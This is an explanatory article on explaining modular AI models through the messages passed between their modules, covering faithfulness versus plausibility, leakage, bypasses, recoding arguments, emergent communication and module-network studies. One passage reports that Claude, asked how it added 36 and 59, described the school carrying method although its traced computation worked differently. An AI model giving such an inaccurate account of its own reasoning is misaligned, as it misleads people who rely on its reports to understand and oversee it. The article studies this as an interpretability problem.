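# Explaining an AI model through the messages between its modules, and why that communication is hard to configure

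## Background: modules, messages and two standards for an explanation

A modular AI model consists of separate parts, each with its own job, that pass intermediate results to one another. If people can read those results, they may be able to use them to explain a decision. For example, they might see that one part found certain objects, another counted them, and the answer came from the count. Researchers have built such models to answer questions about images and texts, predict the state of bacterial cells and analyse brain scans. The usual alternative, one large neural network, gives an answer without readable reasons. However, the parts of a modular model usually learn from data what to pass on, and nothing guarantees that they learn what their names suggest.

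### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A picture goes in as a vector, a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the total, for instance replacing anything negative with zero. Each layer passes its results to the next until the last layer outputs an answer, such as the probability that a sentence about the picture is true.

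Training sets the weights automatically, using examples with known right answers and a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. A common loss is L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1. For each weight w, the training procedure calculates how L would change if w rose slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that reduces L. The new weight is w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. The procedure repeats this over many examples until the loss stops falling. Because L depends only on the final answer, two networks that reach the same answers by different internal routes have the same loss, and training does not favour the one whose route a person could follow.

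So the network works, although nobody has written down how. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that language models learn as "inscrutable" to their own developers. Printing out the weights would not help much, because large language models have hundreds of billions of them, and Ehsan and Riedl (2024) point out in *Explainable AI Reloaded* that the raw values mean nothing to most people until another method turns them into a picture or a text. Researchers can still interpret some of what is inside. The company Goodfire argues that single units are more interpretable than researchers had assumed, and that most of them have one nameable role, according to testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Explaining a large network in full is harder. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued that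 goal, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted substantially towards nearer-term safety work.

### "All the dogs are black"

The modular proposal is to put something readable between smaller networks, whose insides may stay as obscure as before. A much-studied version is the neural module network, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues described in 2016. It turns a sentence into a small program and runs the program on a picture. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, use the sentence "All the dogs are black", which becomes

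`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

In words: the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs.

Take a picture with three dogs, two of them black, and add a black cat and a ball. Before any module runs, an object detector draws a box around each thing in the picture. `find` receives the word "dogs" and puts out, for every box, the probability that the box belongs in its result. `filter` receives those probabilities and the word "black", and puts out a new set. If both did their jobs, the results would look roughly like this (the numbers are invented):

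| Box | `find[dogs]` | `filter[black](find[dogs])` |
|---|---|---|
| first black dog | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| second black dog | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| brown dog | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| black cat | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ball | 0.01 | 0.00 |

`count` turns each column into a number by simple addition. This gives 2.92 and 1.92, close enough to 3 and 2, and `equal` compares the counts and returns False. The cat is black, but `filter` should keep only the black things that `find` passed on, so the cat stays near zero in both columns. A person can now say that the answer is False because one of the three dogs is brown, and can point to the box that dog is in.

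### What passes between the parts

Each of the four commands is a *module*, a part of the model with its own intended job, inputs and outputs. A *message* is whatever one module passes to another. The module that produces it is the *sender*, and the module that uses it is the *receiver*. For example, `filter` receives a message from `find` and sends one to `count`.

Messages come in many forms. *Neural network gradient-based learning of black-box function interfaces* (2019) gives the example of a language model that sends selected words to WordNet, a database of synonyms and antonyms. The choice of words is a clue to the prediction. *Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data* reviews a model of the bacterium *E. coli* in which some modules pass on predicted quantities from one layer of the cell's chemistry, such as its proteins. A module may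 also pass on only part of the input, such as two sentences of a long review, as the basis for the decision. Researchers call such a selection a *rationale*.

*Routing* means deciding which modules run on an input and which outputs reach which modules. Here the program does the routing. Subramanian and colleagues supplied correct programs for their image model, but for questions about text they trained a parser, another network that writes the program. *Toward human-level concept learning* compares the modules' restricted inputs and outputs to software interfaces. Because every module accepts and returns one of a few agreed types, a separate network can learn to choose modules and connect them in different orders.

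People seldom have the right column of probabilities for every picture, but they do have the right final answer, True or False. *Joint training* computes the loss on that answer and sends the correction back through `equal`, `count`, `filter` and `find`, adjusting the weights of every module that has any. It corrects `find` for missing dogs only to the extent that the misses made the final answer worse.

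This allows *leakage*, where a message carries information beyond its stated meaning. Suppose `find` learned to give 0.97 to every black dog and 0.91 to every brown one. A reader would take both numbers to mean "dog", but the receiving module could use the difference to tell the colours apart.

A *bypass* lets information reach a module without passing through a message. Subramanian and colleagues describe one version of `count` that receives the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it can learn to do part of the work of `find` and `filter` itself. Modern text encoders can create another bypass because they process the whole sentence before producing a vector for each word. In "black dogs", the vector for "dogs" may already contain "black", so `find` could pick out only the black dogs even though the program shows it receiving only "dogs".

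One way to catch such things is an *intervention*, which means changing a message by hand while the model runs. If we raise the brown dog's value in `filter`'s column from 0.04 to 0.95, the second count should go from 2 to 3 and the answer should flip to True. If the answer stays False, something other than that message is determining it. Interventions also work on networks without modules. While Claude, Anthropic's language model, was answering a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the company's researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. They first had to find where the network represented Texas, whereas the designer of the dogs model already knows which message to change.

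### Reading the messages, or adding a second method

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates two questions an explanation might answer: how the model works, and what else we can learn from it. An explanation based on the messages between modules is an attempt to answer the first. Much of the field instead uses *post hoc* methods, which are separate from the model and applied after training, on models that nobody designed to be interpretable.

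LIME, a well-known post hoc method described in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), divides a picture into patches, greys out various combinations of them and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the output from which patches were visible, giving more influence to variations close to the original picture. The explanation consists of the few patches with nonzero weights. On the dogs picture, LIME might well highlight the brown dog, but it would not show whether the model had counted anything. The result also depends partly on what is used to cover the patches.

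*A Field Guide to Scientific XAI* (Quinn, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between labour and reliability. Post hoc methods are available off the shelf and work on models somebody else built, but small changes in the data can alter their explanations. An interpretable model has to be designed from scratch, which may be a research project in itself. The guide also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a post hoc explanation must be inadequate, because if it captured the model completely, one could use the explanation instead of the model.

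The line is blurrier than this suggests. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, describe a very large decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions. Each step can be inspected, but the whole tree is too large for anyone to understand, so a program extracts a few short rules from it. The program runs after the tree is built, but its rules can still be entirely true of the tree. Sokol and Vogt judge an explanation by whether its information comes from the model itself or from a separate explanatory model. By that standard, software that turns the table above into "one of the three dogs is not black" still gives an explanation from the messages, while a text generator trained to imitate human-written explanations does not, even if it writes well.

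### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reached its decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two separate because an explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is right.

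Claude's explanation of its own arithmetic can be plausible without being faithful. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. The school method does give 95, so a reader has no reason to doubt the account, but Claude did not use that method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately.

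For faithful without plausible, the best case I know of in medicine would be hard to invent.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the rest as outpatients. One system, built from readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were at *lower* risk. The system did use this rule, but no doctor would accept it as a reason to send an asthmatic home. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had put asthmatic patients straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Because the rule was readable, people could spot it and remove it. The project's neural networks were more accurate and had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but the team did not use them on patients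 because nobody could tell what else they had learned.

The asthma rule helped its readers even though it looks bad. A plausible but unfaithful explanation harms its readers, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

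Jacovi and Goldberg warn that somebody has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", and this applies to modular models too. The dogs program reads just as sensibly whether or not `find` finds dogs. Subramanian and colleagues therefore introduced *module-wise faithfulness*, the degree to which each module's output is what its stated job requires, and found that training on final answers alone does not ensure it.

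This is a narrower idea than faithfulness in general, and an explanation can meet one standard without meeting the other. Suppose `find` mistakes the cat for a dog and gives it 0.9, so `count` arrives at four. The message is an accurate record of what the rest of the model used, and it shows where the error came in, but `find` has failed at its job. Both kinds of faithfulness are also matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies and so will be inaccurate for some inputs, and that the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

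### Modular transparency and its missing rules

*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) uses the term *modular transparency* for networks of modules whose interactions people can see, though the modules themselves are usually black boxes. The hope is to understand the system from the messages between its modules.

Messages between modules vary a lot in how much they reveal. The standard example is an image classifier by Jimmy Ba and colleagues that uses five networks to examine a picture one patch at a time. One produces a starting vector from the whole image, one turns each patch and its position into a vector, one accumulates these vectors, one picks the next position, and one names the object. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* calls the system interpretable because a person can review the sequence of positions.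 The sequence does show where each patch came from, but the information the model took from each patch is in vectors that nobody can read.

Rahman and colleagues write that modular transparency has "no fixed design rules" and that building such a model is largely a matter of intuition. The form of the explanation is not fixed either, and getting a meaningful one may take considerable effort and some help from post hoc methods. Quinn and colleagues similarly write that transparent models in general need a new design for each new problem. The literature does describe a set of decisions that every designer faces, and these decisions interact. For instance, giving the `count` module the image features may improve the counting, but it also opens a bypass.

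1. The modules. Someone has to decide that finding dogs and filtering by colour are separate jobs, and how small a job should be.
2. The connections. Quinn and colleagues distinguish flat arrangements, in which modules work independently, from hierarchical ones, in which some build on others, and sequential ones, in which each builds on all that came before. The designer must also settle who does the routing, and which modules may see the original input.
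3. The form of the messages: probabilities, named concepts, selected words, sentences or plain vectors. A vector can carry more and tells a reader less.
4. The training. The modules can learn together from final answers, or separately from examples of their own jobs, where somebody has the labels.
5. The explanation. Five boxes make a readable table, but a model with hundreds of messages needs a way to choose among them and put them into words or pictures for a particular audience.
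6. The tests, which have to establish whether the explanation is true of the computation and not merely whether people like it.

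## Why training on final answers does not settle what the messages mean

A modular model can get its answers right even if its modules don't send each other what their names suggest. For almost any set of readable messages, there is an unreadable set that leads to exactly the same answers, so a loss computed on the answers is the same for both.

### Recoding a message and undoing it

The sender s turns an input x into a message s(x), and the receiver r turns the message into an answer r(s(x)).

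1. Suppose r(s(x)) is the right answer for every x.
2. Pick any invertible recoding g. This is a rule that replaces each message with another and never gives two different messages the same replacement. Swapping "yes" and "no" is one example.
3. Build a new sender that works out the old message and then recodes it: s′(x) = g(s(x)).
4. Build a new receiver that undoes the recoding and then does what the old receiver did: r′(m) = r(g⁻¹(m)).
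5. The new pair's answer is r′(s′(x)) = r(g⁻¹(g(s(x)))) = r(s(x)), the same as before for every input.

Both pairs therefore have the same loss. More training examples would not distinguish them, because both pairs give the same answer on every example. The argument assumes that the modules are flexible enough to learn s′ and r′, which large neural networks usually are.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves a related theorem about networks that learn from inputs alone, without target answers. Such a network cannot reliably separate the underlying factors of its data unless somebody builds in assumptions about both the model and the data. The true factors and a scrambled version of them produce the same data with the same probability, so they "look the same", as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled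 Representations* (2020) puts it.

### Two facts on two wires

Suppose the sender sees a picture and the receiver has to say whether it shows a dog but no cat. Two wires connect them, and each can carry a 0 or a 1. The readable code puts "there is a dog" on one wire and "there is a cat" on the other. Here it is next to a recoded version, in which the second wire carries "exactly one of the two is there":

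| Picture | Readable code | Recoded | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog only | 1 0 | 1 1 | yes |
| cat only | 0 1 | 0 1 | no |
| both | 1 1 | 1 0 | no |
| neither | 0 0 | 0 0 | no |

The receiver should answer yes when it gets 1 0 with the readable code, or 1 1 with the other code. Both rules are equally hard to learn. But with the other code, somebody who believes that the second wire means "cat" will see 1 1 for a picture of a lone dog and wrongly conclude that the model detected a cat, even though the model's answer is right.

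With four kinds of picture and four settings of the wires, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 one-to-one codes. In 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them, each wire carries one fact, because the facts can go on the wires in two orders and each wire can be negated or not (when negated, 1 might mean "no dog"). In the other 16, one wire carries "exactly one of the two is there" or its negation, while the other carries a single fact or its negation. A receiver that can compute any function of the two wires does equally well with all 24.

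The 8 codes are readable in the loose sense that a person with a few labelled pictures could work out which fact each wire carries and whether its values are flipped. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) use the same criterion in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They count a model as having the intended meanings if its messages match the true facts up to reordering the facts and relabelling the values of each, provided the receiver undoes those changes. Their formula for the number of such solutions gives 2! × 2! × 2! = 8 here. No pairing of wires with facts will recover the meanings of the 16 mixed codes.

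### The code, the division of labour and surplus information

Recoding changes only how the message expresses its content. Training on final answers also doesn't determine which module does which part of the work. The sender in the example could answer the whole question itself, send the answer on the first wire and keep the second at 0, and the receiver would only have to copy the answer. Nobody could then work out from the message whether there was a cat, so this is more than a recoding. The `find` module doing part of `filter`'s work is the same kind of problem. Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernández-Tejera (2021), in *Design and independent training of composable and reusable neural modules*, warn that modules trained jointly may adapt to accidental relations between them and then fail in new arrangements. They propose training each module separately, with a specified type of message.

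Bortolotti and colleagues show how badly a model can fail when its modules divide the work wrongly. Their model had to say whether the sum of two handwritten digits was odd. The training pairs were both even, both odd, or odd then even, but never even then odd. With this data, the sender can reduce each digit to "odd" or "even" and the receiver can learn to subtract instead of adding. The model scored 0.99 on familiar kinds of pair and 0.01 on the missing kind. (These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.) Training the sender on labels for every digit raised the score on the missing kind to 0.40. It reached 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the receiver on the true digits.

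A message may also carry *surplus information*, as in the earlier example, where the dog probabilities were slightly higher for black dogs than for brown ones. The surplus doesn't change the loss if the receiver ignores it, but it lowers the loss if the receiver can use it to improve the answer. Joint training can therefore favour the unreadable message over the readable one.

### Do simpler receivers help?

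Real receivers are limited in what they can compute, and designers often add *regularization*, a penalty on large weights or strong activity that pushes a network towards simpler solutions. This could favour the readable code if that code is also the simplest.

The two-wire example shows when that hope is justified. Suppose the receiver can only take a weighted sum of the wires and answer yes if the total passes a threshold. For "a dog but no cat", all 24 codes still work, since a threshold can pick out any one of the four wire settings. For "is there a dog?", 16 work. If the receiver must answer both "is there a dog?" and "is there a cat?", each with its own weights and threshold, only the 8 readable codes work. But for "is there exactly one of the two?", all 16 mixed codes work and none of the readable ones do. Using a simple receiver therefore favours whichever code makes its task easy,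 and that code is readable only when the tasks are to report the readable facts.

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves something similar for messages made of real numbers. If the receiver can be any weighted sum W of the message f(x), multiplying the message by an invertible matrix L need not change the final answers, because training can replace W with WL⁻¹. Requiring the receiver to be linear is therefore not enough to settle what the message means, but also requiring it to be *sparse*, so that it uses only a few entries of the message, can be. Suppose many tasks share one sender, each task depends on a different handful of facts, and each receiver may use no more entries than its task has relevant facts. Then the best message must consist of the true facts, up to order and scale. The theorem needs infinitely many sufficiently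 varied tasks, so it doesn't guarantee this result in practice, though it can still serve as a guide.

Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments show how much depends on the task. The researchers trained models on final answers, matched the learned concepts to the true ones as favourably as possible, and scored both. "Given" means they built the correct rule into the receiver.

| Task | Receiver | F1, answers | F1, messages |
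|---|---|---|---|
| add two digits | given | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| add two digits | learned | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| is the sum odd? | given | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| is the sum odd? | learned | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| classify scenes of simple objects | given | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| classify scenes of simple objects | learned, linear | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The linear receiver in the last row is about as simple as receivers get, but its messages were still mostly wrong. Simplicity made things worse in the odd-sum task, because two of the other models the team tested used only about two of the ten available digit values, which is all the task requires. Regularization did help with plain addition. Removing a small term that spreads the sender's predictions over the available values lowered the learned model's score for its messages from 0.99 to 0.74.

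The messages can be wrong even when the receiver is fixed and correct. A fixed receiver cannot adapt to recoded messages, so it rules out most recodings, but it permits any that leave its answers unchanged. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A sender that reports each as the other gets every decision right, even if the training data contain every combination. It would explain a stop for a pedestrian by reporting a red light. In an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the same sender would make the ambulance drive at pedestrians.

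*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such mix-ups to symmetries in the rule, and describes a procedure that searches for them and adds constraints until they are gone. For some rules, there is a quick check that Marconato and colleagues take from earlier work. When one sender reads each digit separately, the check is whether the rule gives different answers for different digits when both inputs are the same digit. Addition does, since 3 + 3 is 6 and 4 + 4 is 8, so with enough varied examples a model that gets the sums right must get the digits right. When the question is whether the sum is odd, every such pair gives the same answer, so the guarantee does not hold.

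Nine ordered pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, so a sender cannot determine from that total alone which pair it is looking at. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) resolves this ambiguity by using a single labelled image of each digit.

Regularization can favour one fact per unit even without such labels, but small changes in the data can reverse this. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that must preserve all the facts, cannot have negative activity and are penalized for activity. Suppose two uncorrelated facts each range from −1 to 1. A unit that carries one of them needs a constant of 1 added to keep its activity from going negative. A unit that carries their sum needs 2, if the data include cases where both facts are at −1. The relevant part of the penalty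 is the square of the constant, so it is 1² + 1² = 2 for two separate units and 2² = 4 for the mixed unit. If the sum never falls below −1 in the data, the mixed unit needs a constant of only 1, and its penalty drops to 1, below that of the separate units. In one of the paper's experiments, removing a single data point was enough to turn a separated code into a mixed one. When the data include all the extreme combinations, the separated code always has the lowest penalty.

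### Messages made of symbols

Designers often prefer messages made of words or other discrete symbols because these at least look readable, but such messages are harder to train. A small change to the sender's weights usually doesn't change which symbol it chooses, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. When the choice does change, the loss jumps. Joint training therefore has no useful gradient to pass back to the sender, and researchers use one of three main workarounds.

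The *score-function estimator*, also called REINFORCE, treats the choice of message as random. The sender gives each message m a probability π(m), draws one and gets a reward R(m) that depends on the final answer. The average reward is J = Σ π(m)R(m), and its gradient is the average of R(m) ∂log π(m)/∂w over the messages drawn. Training therefore makes a message more probable in proportion to the reward it earned. The gradient estimate is correct on average and needs only the outcome from the receiver, so the receiver could be a database or a person. However, the estimate is noisy. The reward is a single number for the whole message, so if an eight-symbol message fails, the reward doesn't show which symbol was at fault. Subtracting a typical reward from R reduces the noise without changing the estimate's average, but training may still need a great many attempts.

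*Gumbel-softmax* replaces the choice with a blend. The sender gives symbol i a score ℓᵢ and adds random noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Picking the symbol with the highest total would be an exact random draw from the sender's probabilities. Instead, the sender transmits every symbol at once, with weights

yᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

These weights vary smoothly, so gradients can pass through them. Lowering the temperature τ brings the message closer to a single symbol but makes the gradients more erratic. At a high temperature, the message might be 60% "dog" and 40% "cat", and the receiver can learn to use the proportions. This unwanted extra information disappears when the finished model switches to real symbols, so performance may drop.

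The *straight-through estimator* sends a discrete symbol forward, so the receiver never sees a blend of symbols, but it calculates the gradient as if the choice had been smooth. That gradient is for a different function from the one the model ran, so it is biased, and a step may fail to reduce the loss. Like Gumbel-softmax, the estimator needs a receiver that can pass gradients back.

The freedom to recode remains, but the training signal affects which code a network ends up with. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), one network received worked examples of a change to a grid, such as a rotation or a recolouring, and sent eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. A second network received only the symbols and a new grid, and had to make the same change. On three-step changes that were new to both networks, the pair succeeded in 15.8% of cases when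 the sender learned from reward alone, 19.1% when gradients from the receiver's error passed back through the symbols, and 19.2% when the messages were real-valued vectors instead. In these runs, the sender's visual part had been trained separately beforehand. When all parts had to learn through the symbols, success fell to 1.7% with reward and 7.7% with gradients.

The two methods led to different codes. In a further test with 239 families of puzzle rules, the reward-trained sender used about 50 messages, each shared by many rules. A message identified its rule 9% of the time, compared with 42% when the sender was trained with gradients. Reward training could also collapse. If the sender sends the same message for every input, the receiver learns to ignore it, and then changing the message doesn't increase the reward. When training mixed easy and hard changes from the start, this collapse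 reduced success on the new three-step changes to 2.3%. Adding a term that favoured input-dependent messages brought it back to 15.0%.

### The languages that networks invent

Capone's experiment belongs to the field of *emergent communication*, in which networks trained to cooperate invent their own signals. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes the standard set-up, the signalling game. A sender sees an object and sends a message, a receiver picks an object from several candidates, and both get a reward if the pick is right. The messages mean nothing at first. The review lists explainable models among the possible applications, but most of these applications depend on the invented language resembling a human one.

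Training on final answers alone generally does not settle what the messages mean. Boldt and Mortensen found no work that had tried to recreate human language as a whole, only studies of one feature at a time. The feature that matters most for explanations is *compositionality*, where the meaning of a phrase comes from its parts, as with "black dog". Capone found little of it. The message for a pair of operations contained the usual message for one of them in 4% of cases with reward training and 2% with gradient training, against about 1% by chance. The receiver still depended on the messages. With gradient training, the share of grid cells it got right on held-out pairs of operations fell from 0.87 to 0.35 when it got a message meant for a different case. A new receiver could also learn the code from scratch, so messages can be essential to the answer and usable by other receivers even when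 people can't read them.

Some pressures do make these languages more human-like. Boldt and Mortensen report that passing a language from generation to generation can favour compositional codes. Having many partners is another such pressure. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained populations of networks that took turns as speaker and listener and had no access to one another's internal states. The networks settled on shared conventions, and more widely shared languages were easier to learn. Having many partners should therefore discourage private codes between two particular modules, but it does not make the shared code a human one, because the recoding argument also applies to a whole population that adopts the same g.

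Resemblance to human language may not show what the messages mean either. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) tunes a signalling game until the statistics of its messages are close to those of human text, and the resulting language is unusually useful for preparing networks to learn human languages. But if two words swapped meanings throughout and the receiver adjusted, the statistics of the vocabulary could stay the same. Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, found that invented languages tend to fuse several grammatical attributes into one unit, as human languages do. For example, the "-o" in Spanish "hablo" ("I speak") marks person, number and tense at once. This fusion conflicts with a design in which each wire carries one fact.

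The remaining option is to let the networks develop their own code and translate it afterwards. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) does this with a technique that learns to translate between two languages without matched pairs of sentences. Languages from games with more varied content were easier to translate. But a fluent translation may not explain the receiver's answer, because the translator is another trained network and can produce a sensible sentence about the picture even if the receiver used different information from the message. Testing this would require changing the message in a way that changes its translation, then checking whether the receiver's answer changes to match.

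## Dividing a task into modules and checking that each does its part

Training on final answers doesn't determine what the messages mean, so designers try to set their meaning through the model's structure, as in neural module networks. By 2018 these networks answered complicated questions about simple pictures with high accuracy, but researchers had mostly judged the modules by looking at a few examples. In 2020 a team scored the modules' outputs systematically and found that many were wrong.

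### Learning the program and the modules together

A parser reads the question and writes a program, also called a *layout*, which the modules carry out. For "How many objects are right of the blue object?", the layout could be

`Answer['how many'](Transform['right'](Find['blue']()))`

`Find` marks the blue object on a grid laid over the picture, `Transform` moves the marks to the area on the object's right, and `Answer` produces the number. The messages between the modules are attention maps, which are grids of numbers that are high where a module has marked the picture and low elsewhere.

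Questions like this come from CLEVR, a test with 100,000 computer-generated pictures of simple objects and ten questions about each. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) compared their model, Stack-NMN, with three earlier ones. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Trained with human-written layouts | Trained without them |
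|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | 83.7 | 69.0 |
| PG+EE | 96.9 | did not converge |
| TbD | 99.1 | not possible |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5 | 93.0 |

The three earlier models choose exactly one module at each step. As with messages made of discrete symbols, this leaves no useful gradient for training the parser. The parser also can't learn when to call `Find` until `Find` does something useful, and `Find` can't learn its function until the parser calls it at the right times.

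Stack-NMN doesn't commit to one module. At each step, a controller gives every module m a weight wₘ, with the weights adding up to 1, and picks out the question words that the modules should act on. All the modules run, and the model averages the results:

new memory = Σ wₘ × (memory after module m has run)

If `Find` has a weight of 0.7 and `Transform` 0.3, the new memory is 70% `Find`'s result and 30% `Transform`'s. Changing 0.7 to 0.71 changes the answer slightly, so the loss has a gradient that training can use to work out which weights the controller should raise.

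The memory is a *stack*. Each module takes its input maps off the top and puts its result back there, so a module that compares two maps takes the top two. To make this work with gradients, the model marks the top of the stack with a vector p that has a 1 for the top slot and 0 for the others. To add a map z, it moves the 1 up a slot and changes the contents Aᵢ of every slot to Aᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + zpᵢ, which overwrites the new top slot and leaves the rest unchanged. To take a map off, it reads the top slot by computing Σ Aᵢpᵢ, then moves the 1 back down. These steps use only multiplication and addition, so they still work when p is a blend of several positions. After each averaging step, the model sharpens p until it is close to a single position again.

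Once trained, the model hardly blends modules. At a typical step, it puts over 98% of the weight on one module, or over 99.99% if it learned from human-written layouts. The small remaining weight still affects some answers. When Hu and colleagues made the trained model use only the module with the highest weight, accuracy for the version trained without layouts fell from 93.0% to 90.0%.

These scores don't show that `Find` locates objects. Stack-NMN's `Answer` module, which handles counting, checking whether something exists and describing it, receives the image's visual features as well as the attention map, so it could do some of the recognition itself. MAC, a network without modules, scored 98.9%, so high accuracy doesn't require them. People in Hu and colleagues' study also found it harder to predict when a model trained on human-written layouts would fail. Hu and colleagues suspected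 that such a model may learn to produce a sensible layout without solving the problem that way.

### How to score a module

Subramanian and colleagues studied module networks using NLVR2, a dataset of sentences that are each true or false of a pair of photographs. They supplied the correct program for each sentence, so the parser could not make mistakes and any wrong output came from a module. They generated these programs automatically from step-by-step breakdowns that crowd workers had written, which gave 26,311 programs for training.

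For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. The model could choose only among boxes proposed by its object detector, so its selections had to be matched to the hand-drawn boxes. A box counted as selected if its probability was above 0.5, and as right if the area it shared with a hand-drawn box was more than half of the total area the two covered. *Precision* is the share of selected boxes that are right, and *recall* is the share of hand-drawn boxes that the module found. If an image has three dogs and `find[dogs]` selects two of them and a ball, both are 2/3. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), and the overall score is the average F1 over all examples. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

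| Model | Accuracy (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, context removed | 67.3 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pretrained modules | 69.6 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, both changes | 68.7 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The first row is the ordinary design. It scored almost as high as LXMERT, the non-modular network it was built on, which scored 71.7%, but its modules' outputs were close to useless as an explanation. With all the examples pooled, only 7% of the boxes that the modules selected were right. The F1 of 0.11 is much lower than the precision and recall, both 0.39, because it is averaged over examples, and high precision and high recall mostly occurred in different examples.

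The ordinary design learns only from the final answer, "true" or "false", of a program with up to 13 modules, so many mistakes within the program go uncorrected. In the dogs example from the start, `find[dogs]` missed a dog because it was doing part of `filter`'s job, yet the model still correctly answered "false". In another case, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three.

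The best model scored 0.47, about half of the possible 0.89, but lost 2.5 points of accuracy. The size of the improvement depends on the scoring. With pooled examples, F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.38. It rose from 0.25 to 0.62 under a more lenient version that doesn't penalize a module for selecting a box that partly overlaps the right one. The same models ranked first and last each time, but a person reading the best model's messages would still see many wrong boxes, especially for unusual objects. `find[dogs]` scored 0.71 on average, while `find` scored 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins.

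### Keep the receiver weak

The three `count` modules in the table differ in how much of the other modules' work they could do. All three take as input the probability pᵢ that each box belongs in the count.

Layer-count is the version with the bypass described earlier, because it also receives the boxes' visual features. It sums the features, weighted by the probabilities, and passes the total through two small neural networks. If these networks learn to recognize the objects, training doesn't push `find` to improve.

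Sum-count ignores the features and computes Σ pᵢ. It has no weights to train, so the only way for the model to count three dogs is for the probabilities to add up to 3. If the total is too low, training directly corrects the modules that produced the probabilities. The right total doesn't guarantee the right boxes, since three cats also add up to 3, but a `find` module that picks cats will give wrong totals for other pictures. But Sum-count counts badly. If the detector draws two boxes around one dog, Sum-count gets 2, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add a nonexistent object to the count.

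Graph-count is a compromise. It also ignores the visual features, but it has a few hundred adjustable weights that let it learn to merge overlapping boxes and discount unlikely ones. It recovered 1.2 points of the accuracy that Sum-count had lost, with the same F1.

Weakening the receiver raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.28. The rest of the improvement came from changes to the sending modules' inputs and training.

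### Remove the context from the inputs

In one of the test pictures, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas. The sentence also contained the word "eating", which the text encoder had presumably mixed into the vector for "llamas", so that `find` searched for llamas that were eating, and the picture had none. Subramanian and colleagues fixed this by blanking out every word except the ones meant for the module before encoding the text. With that change, `find` selected the right boxes.

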